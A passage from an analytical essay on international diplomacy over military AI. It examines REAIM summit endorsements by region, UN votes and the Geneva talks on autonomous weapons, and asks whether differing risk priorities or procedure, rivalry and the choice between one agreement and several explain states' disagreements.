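The attendance figure for 2023 is an estimate based on a Courthouse News report that 20 states at the summit had not signed by the end. The figures for 2024 come from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Russia's missing signature that year is not evidence of its priorities because, according to DW, the organisers had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine.

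The 45 states on the list published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs are very unevenly spread across the UN's regional groups.

| Regional group | Endorsed the 2026 document | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4 of 54 | 7% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 of 33 | 9% |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 of 54 | 11% |
| Eastern Europe | 10 of 23 | 43% |
| Western Europe and others | 22 of 29 | 76% |

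The list does not show which of the other states declined and which never came to A Coruña.

Different rankings explain some refusals. In 2025, Latin American and Caribbean participants told Afina that the first two documents should have put more emphasis on preventing and reducing risks, while many Europeans and North Americans liked how the documents treated risk. Several Latin American states also objected to the reference to nuclear weapons in 2024. The 2026 document left out human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), but only Chile, Ecuador and Panama endorsed it from that region. African participants had welcomed the earlier documents' attention to armed groups, yet only Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal endorsed the new one. Meeting a region's concern, or removing something it disliked, was evidently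 not enough to win its support.

Governments with different rankings have also endorsed the same text. Pakistan, which ranks nuclear weapons as the top risk, signed the 2026 document alongside Kenya and Ghana, whose region stresses armed groups. China and the United States endorsed the 2023 document but rejected the 2026 one. Rivalry and a change of government in Washington explain this better than a change in how they see the risks.

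The document that China refused to endorse in 2024 called for human control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use them, so China was not rejecting human control over nuclear weapons altogether. It may have found the document's wider wording excessive, or preferred a bilateral statement to a forum led by American allies.

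Many of the other reasons that states gave Afina were about procedure:

- Some saw REAIM as led by the West and feared double standards.
- A significant number doubted that a forum outside the UN could last, and several wanted formal talks to stay inside it.
- Some had no ministry clearly in charge of military AI, and separate invitations to different ministries had caused tension within governments.
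- A few first saw the 2024 text at the summit, too late for the approvals they needed.
- Some had trouble getting visas or working in English.

These problems would remain even if all states ranked the risks alike. Slow approval may explain the ten endorsements that arrived after the A Coruña summit, since a government that needs approval from several ministries can rarely sign within two days. Involvement in the preparations may also make states more likely to endorse. Seven states co-hosted regional consultations in 2024 or 2025, and all except Costa Rica endorsed the 2026 document, although states that volunteer to host are probably more favourable to begin with.

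Politics also played a part. Delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements, and Afina said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text, according to Dawn. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing from the list, but Finland and Ukraine are on it, so fear of Russia does not fully explain European refusals.

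Some observers think the newer UN talks drew support away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which lead REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions. But the sponsors' intentions do not determine how other governments use their time. States told Afina that they aimed to put the UN first, particularly when they had little money and few people to send to meetings.

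### Near-unanimity in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in general have won much more support than the summit documents. In November 2025 its First Committee approved the second of these resolutions by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. The Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 80/58, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The A Coruña document was endorsed by 45 states, so at least 122 of the states that voted for the resolution did not endorse that document.

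The resolution was easier to support because it called for little. It urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI at every level from national to global, and arranged three days of talks. It mentioned humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives without putting any of them first, so a government worried about insurgents and one worried about nuclear escalation could both vote for it.

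Russia and the United States were among the five opponents. The United States had backed a similar text in 2024 but now feared centralised control of AI. Ranking the risks differently would not have resolved this objection.

The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants feared unintended escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths, because AI speeds up decisions and can make mistakes. Some warned about nuclear command, but most of the discussion was about conventional operations. Klare does not mention armed groups, which many African states consider the greatest danger. They may have come up anyway, but they were probably not a main theme.

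Participants disagreed more about how strict the rules should be than about which danger to address first. The proposals included:

- a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems
- a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people
- exchanges of information

Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Klare does not link the proposals to particular regions, so we cannot tell from them whether, for example, African states wanted stricter rules than Asian ones. Most participants agreed that further talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states work out possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session. It is unclear whether the Assembly has since voted on a new text.

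### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Support for rules on autonomous weapons is also broad. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The previous year's resolution had 164 votes in favour.

In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement left open whether any future measures would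 be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", but Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The seven states behind the proposal did not all rank the risks the same way. Mexico has stressed the risks to civilians and the use of AI in nuclear command, while Austria has also warned about the misuse of language models. Four of the seven (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) also endorsed the voluntary A Coruña document, so a government can want a treaty and still accept something weaker in the meantime.

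The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If each party had a 1% chance of blocking a proposal, independently of the others, the proposal would pass 28% of the time. Different rankings could produce many such objections, but campaigners mostly blamed Russia and, to a lesser extent, the United States, which want fewer limits on developing these weapons. Those two governments would still have objected if everyone else had agreed on the order of the risks.

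Russia and the United States also voted against the 2025 resolutions on nuclear command and on military AI in general. If they opposed a text only because it addressed the wrong danger, we would expect them to support a text about another one. Their votes could still reflect a ranking if they see falling behind their rivals as the greatest danger, since almost any restriction could increase it. But that ranking would not change if African, Asian and Latin American governments agreed on whether armed groups, civilians or nuclear weapons matter most.

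China's position is less clear, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls it strategically ambiguous. Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark I* reports that at a UNIDIR conference in 2025, China presented lack of trust as the central problem in governing AI. China sees export controls on advanced technology as an attempt to contain it. A common list of priorities would do little to answer that complaint, because it is about rivalry.

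The states that want a treaty could negotiate one by majority vote in another forum, as supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons did in 2017. They would no longer need Russia's agreement, but the main producers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out, just as every nuclear-armed state has stayed out of the nuclear ban.

### Does a ranking determine the form of agreement?

The preferences that Afina recorded in 2024 suggest that how states rank the risks does not determine what kind of rules they want. States that feared the same danger did not consistently prefer the same kind of agreement.

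| Region | Preferred form | Does it follow from the region's ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | A regional instrument, with general global rules and detailed national policies | Partly |
| Asia | Bans on some uses, or decisions case by case | Unclear, since states rank the risks differently |
| Europe and North America | Divided between binding and voluntary rules | Unknown, since no ranking stands out |
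| Latin America and the Caribbean | Legal requirements, political norms, or regulation without prohibitions | No |
| Middle East and neighbours | A formal framework, such as a treaty or a code of conduct | Partly |

Latin America is the clearest example of governments that rank the risks similarly but disagree about rules. Most governments there put organised crime first, but Brazil, Chile and Mexico favour legal requirements, Costa Rica prefers a political process that sets norms, and others want regulation without prohibitions.

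The states that met in Istanbul were particularly worried about holding armed groups to account, and a formal framework could help by setting out who is responsible for what. They thought shared principles might resemble those in NATO's AI strategy, but Afina notes that this would take a great deal of effort among states without an alliance. A code of conduct would do little about armed groups unless it dealt with their suppliers.

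In Europe and North America, supporters of binding rules are inspired by the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier systems but exempts military ones. Governments that oppose binding rules object even to documents that might lead to a treaty. This helps explain why states sometimes resist a voluntary text when they already follow most of it.

Which form of agreement could work depends on the danger, because reducing each one requires different states to cooperate. An army can protect civilians better by training its staff and checking its targets even if no other state does, so national policies are useful on their own. Rules on nuclear command need the cooperation of the nine nuclear-armed states. Keeping AI-guided drones from insurgents needs the cooperation of nearly every supplier, because insurgents can buy from any country still willing to sell to them.

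By this reasoning, African governments that fear armed groups should want a global agreement more than a regional one. A regional agreement could help neighbours stop smuggling and share intelligence, but it could not bind drone makers in China, Iran or Türkiye. But Afina says African states prefer regional rules because they want to act together and think these rules can be more specific than global ones, which have to be general. Many were also waiting for the African Union's AI strategy before finishing their own.

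Some governments put national capacity before any agreement. According to Afina and Mannsperger, Singapore has criticised training programmes that deal only with risks, and sometimes drift towards calls for bans, because it thinks they leave states unable to make their own informed decisions. This is nearly the opposite of the Latin American wish to focus international talks on risks. The two views are hard to combine in one document, so this difference in priorities does make agreement harder. However, the disagreement is about how much weight to give the benefits of AI rather than which risk is worst.

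### One agreement or several?

Governments could negotiate a single agreement on all the risks of military AI or a separate one for each. They are now closer to the second approach, though nobody planned it. In 2024 Afina listed nine parallel processes, including REAIM, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Security Council debates, a political declaration led by the United States, and regional communiqués from Freetown and Belén. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the June talks could lead to one consolidated forum, but says the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult. A single forum would help governments that can spare only one or two officials for the talks.

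The main bargaining advantage of a single agreement is that states can trade concessions. In an invented example, three states are considering two rules. One would require suppliers to keep AI-guided drones from armed groups. The other would limit very fast AI targeting to reduce the risk of escalation between states. The table shows how much each state would gain or lose.

| State | Supplier controls | Limits on fast targeting | Both rules |
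|---|---|---|---|
| State fighting insurgents | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Drone exporter with a nuclear-armed rival | −2 | +6 | +4 |
| Major military power | +1 | −8 | −7 |

If only the first two states were negotiating and each rule were proposed separately, the exporter would reject the supplier controls because it would lose sales, and the state fighting insurgents would reject the limits on targeting because it would lose a useful weapon. But both would gain from accepting the two rules together.

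This trade is possible because the two states rank the dangers differently. If both cared mainly about escalation, they could easily agree to limit fast targeting, but they would have less reason to do anything about armed groups. Different rankings can therefore lead to a broader agreement than identical ones would. This supports Afina's view better than the need to suit local conditions does. It also explains why understanding other governments' reasons is useful, since a government cannot offer a good trade without knowing what the other side wants.

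The more subjects an agreement covers, the more likely it is to include one that a powerful state refuses to discuss. If the military power joined and the talks required consensus, it would block the package because it would lose 7 from it. Separate talks alone would not help, because the exporter would still reject the supplier controls. But if those controls also applied to the exporter's competitors, the exporter might lose few sales and gain a little from safer trade routes. All three states would then accept a separate agreement on supplier controls, although the military power would still block the package.

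A single agreement would also have to define its subject for every purpose at once. Afina and Mannsperger note, for example, that the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun can target incoming missiles largely on its own but does not use AI. A treaty on AI would not cover it, though one on autonomous weapons might. Some states want the two subjects discussed together for this reason. Others told Afina that they feared confusion. Negotiators who have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons may also not want to start again with a wider subject.

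Separate agreements let each group of states move at its own pace, and a failure in one set of talks need not stop the others. Their main weakness is that some dangers may get no talks at all. Autonomous weapons have their own negotiations and AI in nuclear command has its own resolution, but no comparable process covers keeping military AI from armed groups. DW reported that the 2024 summit document mentioned the need to keep AI from helping terrorists and others spread weapons of mass destruction. That is a much narrower problem than insurgents with drones. Many of the governments most worried about armed groups lack the diplomats and money to run a negotiation. The states that could pay for one have other priorities, so a difference in rankings can hurt these governments without causing an open dispute.

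One compromise would be a general treaty with separate protocols. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already works this way, and a state that joins has to accept at least two of its protocols. States could agree on common principles and then join the protocols they cared about most. But the exporter in the example might accept the limits on targeting and skip the supplier controls, which would undo the trade. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring states to accept both protocols or neither. The military power would probably stay out, but it could block the other two only if the talks required its consent.
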